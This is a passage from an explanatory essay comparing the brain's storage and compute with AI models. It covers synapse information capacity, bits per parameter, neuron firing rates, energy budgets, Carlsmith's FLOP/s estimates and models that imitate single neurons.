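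The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many different sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighboring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one before, which gives

log(60) ÷ log(1.17) ≈ 26 sizes

Choosing one of 26 possibilities takes log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

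Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block with a method that does not assume the sizes fill the range without gaps. They sorted 288 spine heads by size into bins as wide as the typical variation within a pair, and needed 24 bins. Each synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which reduces the figure to 4.1 bits.

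The older method was sensitive to outliers. Adding a single very large spine head from another dataset raised its estimate from 26 sizes to 39, while the newer method's estimate rose only from 24 to 25. But the newer estimate has a wide margin of error, about 5 sizes either way, because its measure of precision comes from only 10 pairs.

The number of bits per synapse also varies within the hippocampus. Samavat and colleagues (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, found only 10 distinct synapse sizes in another part of it, or about 3 bits, even after stimulation had increased the number of sizes. Applying 4 or 5 bits to every synapse in a human brain is therefore a guess based on a very small sample of rat tissue.

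If two synapses between the same axon and dendrite nearly always have the same size, the second stores little information that the first does not. An artificial network would represent both with a single weight. When neurons share several synapses in this way, the number of connected neuron pairs may be more comparable to the number of weights than the number of synapses is.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

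Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on random sequences. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so each sequence contained

64 × 11 = 704 bits

Random sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write out all the sequences using the model's predictions. The number of bits the predictions saved is the amount the model had memorized.

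As the researchers added more sequences, this amount rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. That gives

25.1 million bits ÷ 6.86 million parameters ≈ 3.7 bits per parameter

Results for other model sizes were similar, and Morris and colleagues settled on an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no additional data.

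Estimates of storage per parameter depend on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorize random labels, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. All of these figures reflect what training achieved, and different training might store more.

Models have to learn general patterns from ordinary text, because there is far too much of it to memorize. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, or about one part in 2,000. In their experiments with text, models memorized individual passages until they had no capacity left, and then began to learn patterns that apply to many passages.

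### Distinguishable sizes and retrievable memories

The two figures, 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter, measure different things, so their closeness is not good evidence for Kurzweil's premise. Bartol and colleagues counted the synapse settings that an observer can distinguish under a microscope, while Morris and colleagues measured how much data a whole network could reproduce. The model equivalent of the synapse figure would be the number of bits needed to specify a weight's value, which is 16 in a common format. The 3.6 bits include only the information left after losses in training and retrieval.

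A brain can't inspect its own synapses with a microscope. It has to retrieve what they store by sending spikes through them, as *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out, and that can yield much less than the theoretical maximum. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out the randomness of a synapse that responds to only one spike in ten. To match the 8.3% variation in size, the number is

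(1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.083²) ≈ 1,306 spikes

At one spike per second, this takes about 22 minutes. A synapse that responds to half of all spikes needs 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. People recognize a face in a fraction of a second, so they can't be using the full 4.7 bits of each synapse involved.

Theorists who study retrieval therefore count instead the patterns of activity that a network can store and return to. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) calculated this number in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* and expressed the result in bits per synapse. Adding up the information in each synapse separately can also give too low a total. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* describes a model network in which groups of synapses jointly hold information that their members do not hold separately.

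In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments, rather than synapse counts, to estimate how much people learn and retain. As *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains, this avoids the unproven assumption that every synapse adds to the brain's memory. People remembered about 2 bits for each second of study, whether the material was words, pictures or music. Over a lifetime, that comes to roughly a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

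| What researchers measured | Bits each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable synapse sizes | 4.1–4.7 | 200 trillion synapses | 100–120 terabytes |
| Random sequences a model memorized | 3.6 | 1 trillion parameters | 450 gigabytes |
| Random labels a model memorized | 0.78 | 1 trillion parameters | 98 gigabytes |
| What people remember | – | One lifetime | 0.125 gigabytes |

Based on the first two rows, a brain can hold more than 200 times as much information as a model with a trillion parameters. Landauer's estimate instead puts the model ahead by a factor of 3,600, and it amounts to only one bit for every 200,000 synapses.

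Landauer's measure is closer to that of Morris and colleagues, since both concern what can be retrieved from a system. But it does not measure capacity, because nobody has kept adding to a person's memory until the amount retained leveled off. Landauer (1988) made this limit explicit in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. We also learn little from memory experiments about skills such as walking or seeing, which must take up many synapses.

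### What the wiring stores

All these totals leave out where the connections are. In a standard layer of an artificial network, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so all the information is in the weights rather than the wiring. A biological neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and it matters which ones.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated how much information a complete wiring diagram would contain. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ connections, the total is

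10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 460 terabytes. This is eight times as much as the strengths would hold at 4.7 bits each. Zador concluded that in a large, sparsely connected brain, most of the information probably concerns which neurons are connected and only a small part concerns how strongly.

Most of the information in the brain's wiring diagram cannot be inherited, because the genome is too small to hold it. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. At 37 bits per synapse, the wiring diagram is roughly 600,000 times larger. So even if a synapse carries those 37 bits as well as its strength, that may not mean one parameter per synapse is far too few.

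Zador argues that the genome contains rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors", can specify the wiring of a grid of any size. Connections that follow from a rule hold no more information than the rule itself, and connections that form by chance hold no useful information. Only wiring shaped by experience can store what a person has learned.

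That part could still be substantial. A synapse that forms during learning could store log₂(n) bits if it had n possible targets. If an axon passes within reach of 1,000 suitable neurons, the choice among them would hold about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength. Nobody knows how often learning in the human brain uses such choices, so the number of parameters that would match one synapse remains uncertain in both directions, even before accounting for the complexity of whole neurons.

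### Hinton's reading of the gap

In a May 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, suggested that large language models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain does. He said that they have a trillion connections or fewer, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

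If a model knows 300 times as many facts as a person and has a hundredth of the connections, it stores 30,000 times as many facts per connection. But most of a person's synapses are used for other things, such as seeing, moving and keeping balance. If only 1% of them stored the kind of facts people ask GPT-4 about, and only those were counted, the model's advantage would shrink to 300 times.

The remaining advantage may come more from how much text models are trained on than from how densely they store it. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has processed about 150,000 times as much text as a person who has heard or read 200 million. However good the brain's learning algorithm is, a person cannot recall the contents of a book they have never read. People are also unlikely to be limited by storage space. At 17 bits per token, enough to pick one from a vocabulary of about 130,000, a person's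 200 million tokens come to 3.4 billion bits. The distinguishable sizes of 200 trillion synapses could store more than 200,000 times that amount.

Hinton's comparison shows that a machine can hold a great deal of factual knowledge in far fewer than 10¹⁴ connections, which is a problem for anyone who uses the benchmark as a minimum. The comparison is weaker evidence that the brain's way of learning is worse than the machine's.

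### Q Labs' reading

In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap. They work at Q Labs, a research group that wants models to learn more from less data. They think people may be able to learn so much from so little text because they have so many synapses.

Their comparison uses a rule of thumb from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter.

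| | Person | Model by the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Tokens | 200 million | 30 trillion |
| Connections per token | 500,000 | 0.05 |

The values in the last row differ by a factor of 10 million. At the human ratio, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have 15 quintillion parameters (1.5 × 10¹⁹), which is why Vegesna and colleagues say today's networks are too small by seven orders of magnitude. Such a model would also be hard to store. Wright and colleagues calculate that even 10¹⁸ parameters of one byte each would need about 250 square meters of today's densest flash memory.

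Vegesna and colleagues also offer a more modest prescription, based on experiments instead of the brain. They trained many transformers on small, fixed datasets and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The law depends on four quantities:

- U, the number of different tokens in the dataset
- N, the number of parameters in one model
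- R, the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset
- M, the number of models whose predictions are averaged, known together as an ensemble

The predicted loss is the sum of five terms. In this table, ^ marks an exponent, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

| Term | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | E | Text is never completely predictable |
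| Small model | + A / N^α | Larger models do better |
| Tokens seen | + B / (UR)^β | More training text helps, including repeats |
| Overfitting | + P (R − 1)^δ (N / U^γ)^κ | Large models do worse after many passes through little data |
| Ensembling | − F / (N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ | Averaging several models helps, up to a limit |

The first three terms come from Chinchilla, which assumed that a model sees each token once. In that case, R − 1 is zero and the overfitting term disappears. The factor 1 − 1/M is zero for a single model, which gains nothing from ensembling. It is 0.5 for two models and 0.9 for ten, and it never exceeds 1.

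The overfitting term follows *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), which covers training when developers run out of new text. A model learns less from each further pass through the same text, and too many passes can make it worse at predicting new text. Vegesna and colleagues found that large models could go through the text more times without harm if the researchers also increased weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter toward zero and makes the model less likely to fit accidental details. Earlier laws held weight decay constant across model sizes, so they predicted that extra computation on a fixed dataset would eventually do harm.

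With this adjustment, the best number of parameters keeps growing as the computing budget grows, even if the dataset stays the same. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion parameters. Vegesna and colleagues' law gives about 7,000 times as many at a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP:

250 billion × 7,000 ≈ 1.75 quadrillion parameters

or roughly 350 for each token.

### How far the law reaches

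The prescription for 5 trillion tokens lies far outside the experiments. One of the published sets of runs by Vegesna and colleagues used 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. They checked their rules for weight decay and learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) at up to 16 times the computation they had used to fit them, and the results stayed close to the best possible, but this didn't test the parameter count.

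The budget is also enormous. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data center, at its peak speed of 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, would need four and a half years to do 10²⁹ FLOP. Training the 250-billion-parameter model on the same text would take

6 × 2.5 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about 13,000 times less. The law therefore describes what a developer should do with a great deal of spare computing power and no more text. It doesn't follow that a developer with an ordinary budget should build a much larger model today.

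The 1.75 quadrillion parameters are also the sum over every model in the ensemble, not the size of one network. If the ensemble had ten members, for example, each would have 175 trillion. The members run separately, and only their predictions are combined. Vegesna and colleagues produce them by training several models from different random starting points and by saving snapshots of a single model at different moments of its training. Saving snapshots needs no additional training, but it means that the total can include several versions of the same network. The brain's synapses all belong to one connected system, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

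Other experiments suggest that the distinction matters little for prediction. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) compared single models with ensembles of two to four and found that multiplying the total number of parameters by ten removed about 5% of the avoidable loss in both cases, with a slight advantage for the single larger model. This small gain also shows how slowly size alone improves a model when the data are fixed.

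*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) comes closest to a test at human scale because it used 200 million tokens, the amount of text Vegesna and colleagues assume for a person. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, trained with suitable settings and with their outputs averaged, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Together they had 35 parameters per token, or 700 times the Chinchilla ratio. The gain is small compared with the 150,000-fold difference between a person's text and a large model's. No one has trained a model with 500,000 parameters per token, so whether more parameters would close the rest of the gap is still speculation.

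### What a person learns from besides text

The figure of 500,000 connections per token counts all of a person's synapses but only the words. People also learn by seeing, touching and moving. *The restless brain* puts the information leaving the retina at about 10⁶ bits per second. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day receives, over 20 years,

4.2 × 10⁸ seconds × 10⁶ bits per second ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁴ bits

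This is more than 100,000 times the 3.4 billion bits in 200 million tokens. At 17 bits per token, it would equal about 25 trillion tokens, close to the 30 trillion in the model's column. A person would then have about four synapses per token, and the difference from the Chinchilla ratio would fall from a factor of 10 million to a factor of about 80.

That calculation overstates how much people learn from their senses, because what the eye sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, and much of it teaches nothing new. People blind from birth also learn to speak and reason without visual data. They still have hearing, touch and the experience of acting in the world, but their success suggests that visual data is not the main reason people need so little text.

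The comparison also depends on how many synapses take part in learning language. If 5% did, the ratio would be 25,000 per token, and the gap would be 500,000 instead of 10 million. Some of the remaining synapses may never have learned anything. A brain would have to set about 80,000 synapses every second to set each of 200 trillion just once in 80 years. This is possible because one experience can change many synapses at once, but few could receive much individual correction.

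A newborn brain also has a head start because evolution has shaped the rules by which it grows, whereas a language model begins with random parameters. Zador argues that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. The genome's 6 billion bits are nearly twice the raw content of a person's 200 million tokens, although only part of the genome concerns the brain. A later study, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, treats the genome as a heavily compressed version of a network's weights and suggests that the compression favors simple circuits that the brain can reuse and adapt. If that is right, some of the brain's efficiency comes from how its synapses are arranged before learning starts, and adding parameters to a randomly initialized model would not reproduce it.

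Hinton and Q Labs measure efficiency against different resources. Models store more facts per connection, but people learn more per word. A developer with trillions of tokens has good reason to keep the model small because every extra parameter adds to the computation needed for each token. A child has plenty of synapses but hears a limited number of words.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* also suggests that models can need more parameters to learn from limited text than to hold what they have learned. A single model trained to imitate an ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. If brains are similar, a person may need a hundred trillion synapses to learn quickly, while a machine that has already learned the same things could work with far fewer parameters.

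## Are synaptic signals comparable to arithmetic operations?

Kurzweil's fourth premise covers speed as well as storage. It allows one calculation for each signal that crosses a connection, and his total assumes 200 signals a second. Many other estimates of the brain's speed take the same form, a product of three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × average spikes per second × operations per synaptic event

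A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. This table shows the formula's results for 10¹⁴ synapses, first with one operation per event and then with 100.

| Average spikes per second | One operation per event | 100 operations per event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

Kurzweil's figure is at the bottom of the middle column. Using 200 trillion synapses instead of 100 trillion would only double each total, so the firing rate and the number of operations per event matter much more.

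### How often neurons fire

After firing, a neuron cannot fire again for 1 to 2 milliseconds, and for 3 to 4 milliseconds it needs an unusually strong input to do so. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* concludes that neurons generally can't exceed 250 to 1,000 spikes per second. Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second is close to this maximum and seems to come from similar reasoning. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) quotes a 2005 calculation in which Kurzweil gave connections "a reset time of five milliseconds". A connection that resets in 5 milliseconds can work 200 times a second, but it may work far less often.

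The average rate is harder to measure, because electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. AI Impacts cites evidence that about 90% of neurons rarely fire. In one set of recordings from visual areas of the cortex, neurons averaged 3 to 4 spikes per second in cats and 14 to 18 in macaques. If the experimenters missed the quiet 90%, the true averages would be about ten times lower, or 0.3 to 1.8 spikes per second. The bias in human data may be even larger. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant*, the cells that researchers typically record in patients fire tens to hundreds of times a second, while most others may fire a few times a minute or less.

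### What the brain's energy can pay for

The brain's energy supply gives an estimate that does not depend on which cells researchers record. Each spike lets charged atoms into the cell, and pumps then push them out using ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. In 2001, Attwell and Laughlin added up the energy this takes in the rat neocortex. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, reports that they assumed an average of 4 spikes per second and found that the spikes took 47% of the energy and the resulting currents in receiving cells took another 34%.

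*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) adapted this work to humans. Human neurons have longer fibers and more synapses than rat neurons, so Lennie estimated that each spike uses 3.3 times as much energy. He then started with the energy the human neocortex actually uses and calculated how many spikes it could support, rather than assuming a firing rate.

| Energy in the neocortex | ATP molecules per minute |
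|---|---|
| Total, from measurements of glucose use | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| Used by the pumps, about half | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Needed by the pumps even if no neuron fires | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Left for the pumping that spikes require | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

One spike requires about 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules for pumping, and Lennie assumed 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons. The energy left over therefore supports

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 60 seconds) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

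or one spike every six seconds. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once to make spikes as cheap as seemed plausible, the rate rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body.

At Kurzweil's figure of 200 spikes per second, the neocortex would need about 160 times its usual energy. It normally uses 44% of the brain's 20 watts, so it would need roughly 1,400 watts, whereas the whole body uses about 100. Single neurons can fire this fast briefly, but only if most of the others are nearly silent. If an active neuron fires 50 times a second, Lennie's energy budget allows only one neuron in 312 to be active at once.

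Later research has changed some of the inputs. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that older budgets overestimated the energy a spike uses, because only about 25% more sodium enters the cell than the theoretical minimum. A revised rodent budget cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* attributes about 20% of the energy to spikes and about 50% to their effects on receiving cells. Lennie also assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron, two and a half times the average that Tang and colleagues calculated. Correcting either figure lowers the energy needed per spike, so the same energy supports more spikes. But even if sending a spike along the neuron used no energy, and each neuron had only 6,940 synapses, the same energy would support only about 0.7 spikes per second.

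AI Impacts extended Lennie's rate from the neocortex to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to both volume and firing rate, which gives 0.29 spikes per second. The calculation takes the neocortex to be 80% of the brain's volume, a figure that appears to include white matter, but a corrected share of about 70% lowers the result only to 0.26. To allow for errors, AI Impacts gave a range of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. These are averages over neurons, and the average over synapses could differ. For example, if the neurons that fire most often have the most synapses, the average synapse receives spikes at a higher rate than the average neuron sends them.

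With 200 trillion synapses, firing rates of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second produce between 2 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. That is 50 to 1,000 times fewer than the 2 × 10¹⁶ in Kurzweil's calculation.

### Carlsmith's report

A lower count of synaptic events doesn't determine how much arithmetic each one is equivalent to. Carlsmith, a philosopher, examined this question for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task the human brain can.

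Estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain is different from finding the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one other bridge exists. If that bridge is also brick, the number of bricks in it is certainly enough, but a better design might need fewer. If it is steel, we can still estimate how many bricks would do the same job, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith thought that asking for the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s was unclear in the same way.

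He considered four methods.

| Method | How it works | Result in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Add up the cost of modeling the brain's signals | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Scale up from a part of the brain that a program can imitate | 10¹²–10²⁰, from the retina |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy an operation can use | At most about 10²² |
| Communication | Compare the brain's internal traffic with a computer's | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

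The range for the functional method is wide because researchers disagree about what the retina does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a program could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that the job is to detect edges and motion. But the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the research, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for recent neural networks that predict the retina's output. Scaling the estimate up to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

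Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by comparing the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, with an image classifier. An efficient classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If classifying pictures were all the visual cortex did, scaling up by neuron count would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and image classifiers make mistakes that people do not.

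The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could pay for at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

Carlsmith quotes a somewhat higher figure, about 2 × 10²², from the researcher Anders Sandberg. Both figures are upper limits, and real brains probably operate well below them.

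### From one to a hundred FLOP per event

Carlsmith gave the most weight to the mechanistic method. A cell can affect what a person does only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the cell's chemistry. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

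An artificial unit needs a multiplication and an addition for each input. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the multiplication is unnecessary. When a spike arrives, the program adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's charge, which takes one FLOP. Otherwise it does nothing. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, partly because Bartol and colleagues had estimated 4.7 bits for the size of a synapse.

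Real synapses are more complicated than this. They release neurotransmitter partly at random, and the channels on the receiving side open and close over many milliseconds, so the effect of a spike rises and then fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this changing response. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for anything else the simple model omits.

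A program must also calculate when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. A simple model that adds up charge and fires at a threshold takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how channels in a neuron's membrane produce a spike, takes about 1.2 million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is close to the upper part of the range for synapses.

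The estimate for synapses assumes that a program skips the idle ones. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, even if almost none had received a spike. Carlsmith regarded the updates to idle synapses as an engineering problem rather than a feature of the brain. He also thought that learning would fit within his range, since many of the changes involved are slow, but he called the amount of computation it requires a significant source of uncertainty.

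Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He found the arguments for numbers below his range stronger than those for numbers above it. The arguments for lower numbers include that neurons often duplicate one another's work and that evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch.

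He acknowledged that the evidence is weak. He is not a neuroscientist, and the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet in 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. He also left out the resources needed to store and move data.

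### Dendrites and the cost of one neuron

A dendrite can produce spikes of its own, and the effect of one input can depend on which others arrive nearby. Adding up the strengths of active synapses leaves this out because it treats dendrites as simple cables. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, work published in 2003 showed that an artificial network needs at least two layers to predict how a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, responds to its inputs. The first layer represents the branches and the second represents the cell body.

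A second layer need not cost much. Carlsmith credits the argument to Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. Suppose an addition costs 1 FLOP and a nonlinear rule, such as a threshold, costs 10. A neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one rule needs 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply a rule, and the cell body then combines the ten results, the total is

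10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

or 11% more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they can't apply more rules than they have inputs, so even in the extreme case the cost rises only about 11-fold.

This argument compares two programs that process every input at every step. It works less well for a program that acts only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 inputs each spike once per second, an average of one spike arrives each millisecond, and adding it takes 1 FLOP. If the program also had to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, the branches would take 1,000 times as many FLOP as the addition.

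Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the complexity of a neuron. They took a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, sent random spikes to its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and output spikes to the nearest millisecond. As a check, they did the same for a simple neuron model that adds its inputs and fires at a threshold, and found that a network with a single hidden unit could imitate it.

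The detailed neuron was much harder to match. A thorough search of networks in which each layer is fully connected to the next found no good match. Beniaguev and colleagues succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at each moment to a window of recent input. The network had seven layers of 128 units and explained 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. It scored 0.9911 at predicting spikes, where guessing would score 0.5. This score is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond that contains one than in a random millisecond that doesn't.

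The later journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that matching one simulated neuron takes a network of five to eight layers. According to *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research center where the group works, this amounts to 600 to 900 ordinary artificial units. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which respond to a neurotransmitter but let current through only if the surrounding membrane already has the right voltage. Their effect therefore depends on activity at neighboring synapses and lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

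The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. At two FLOP per parameter each millisecond, imitating one neuron takes

9.2 million × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

and imitating 86 billion takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith made a similar calculation and rounded the total to 2 × 10²¹. But most of those neurons are granule cells, which have so few synapses that they should be much easier to imitate. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex reduces the total to about 3 × 10²⁰.

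### A smaller network for the same neuron

The size of a network that imitates a neuron also depends on its design. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that Beniaguev's network performed almost as well with four layers as with seven. A separate four-layer version trained for that paper had 31 million parameters, mainly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

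In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a model structured more like a real neuron and trained it on the same data. It has about 20 memory units that fade at different speeds, so it carries a summary of recent inputs forward instead of recomputing it from a window of past spikes. A second version adds up inputs that are close together on the same dendrite, then combines the sums in a more complex way. For comparison, they used an LSTM, an older type of network with a built-in memory.

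| Model of the same simulated neuron | Parameters | Score for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Spieler and colleagues, smallest accurate version with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Spieler and colleagues, main version with branches | 8,104 | above 0.991 |
| Spieler and colleagues, without branches | 53,000 | about 0.991 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | about 0.991 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 9.2 million | 0.9911 |

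At two FLOP per parameter each millisecond, the version with 8,104 parameters needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. That is less than a thousandth of the computation the first network needed for about the same accuracy. The first network had millions of parameters mostly because its design suited the task poorly.

The result does not mean that neurons are simple. The threshold model did much worse, and Spieler and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the nonlinear combination of inputs. Their most compact model also relies on information about which synapses are neighbors, and it performed worse when they scrambled the order. Human neurons may be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared simulated cells from both species and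 found that networks of the same size predicted the human cells less accurately.

All these experiments imitate simulated cells, not living ones. No one can yet record the input at every synapse of a neuron in a working brain, so it is unknown how often real inputs trigger the complex responses that random spikes produced in the simulation.

### Simulating a neuron and doing its job

Beniaguev's network needs more computation than a simple neuron model, but it runs about 2,000 times faster than the detailed equations it imitates, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021). Three programs can therefore describe the same cell with similar accuracy but need very different amounts of computation. We can't determine from any of them how much of the cell's behavior matters for thinking.

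A simulation of a pocket calculator that tracked the voltage in every transistor would need thousands of operations to add two numbers, although adding them takes only one. Simulating a neuron in detail could likewise take far more operations than the computation it performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a locust neuron that helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. Complicated electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer can do directly with a few operations.

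Another of his examples is a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives. Its synapses and membranes can have very different properties and still produce almost the same rhythm, so a program could reproduce the rhythm without copying each property exactly. But the biologist Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models fail to reproduce. Details that seem unnecessary for producing one rhythm can therefore matter for other tasks, such as this switching.

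A system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith points out that simulating a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. A better test would be to see what tasks a neuron can perform. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested training a living cortical neuron to recognize handwritten digits, which a deep network can do. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons compute far more than they do in simple models. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very skeptical that one neuron could do this.

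Spieler and colleagues showed that one of their artificial units could perform a difficult task. It received a 128 × 128 image one pixel at a time and judged, with 77% accuracy, whether a path connected two dots. A standard transformer learned nothing useful on the same task. But the unit had 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, far more than the researchers needed to match the neuron, and they warned against drawing conclusions from this result about what real neurons can learn.

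### Estimates from 10¹⁴ to 10²¹

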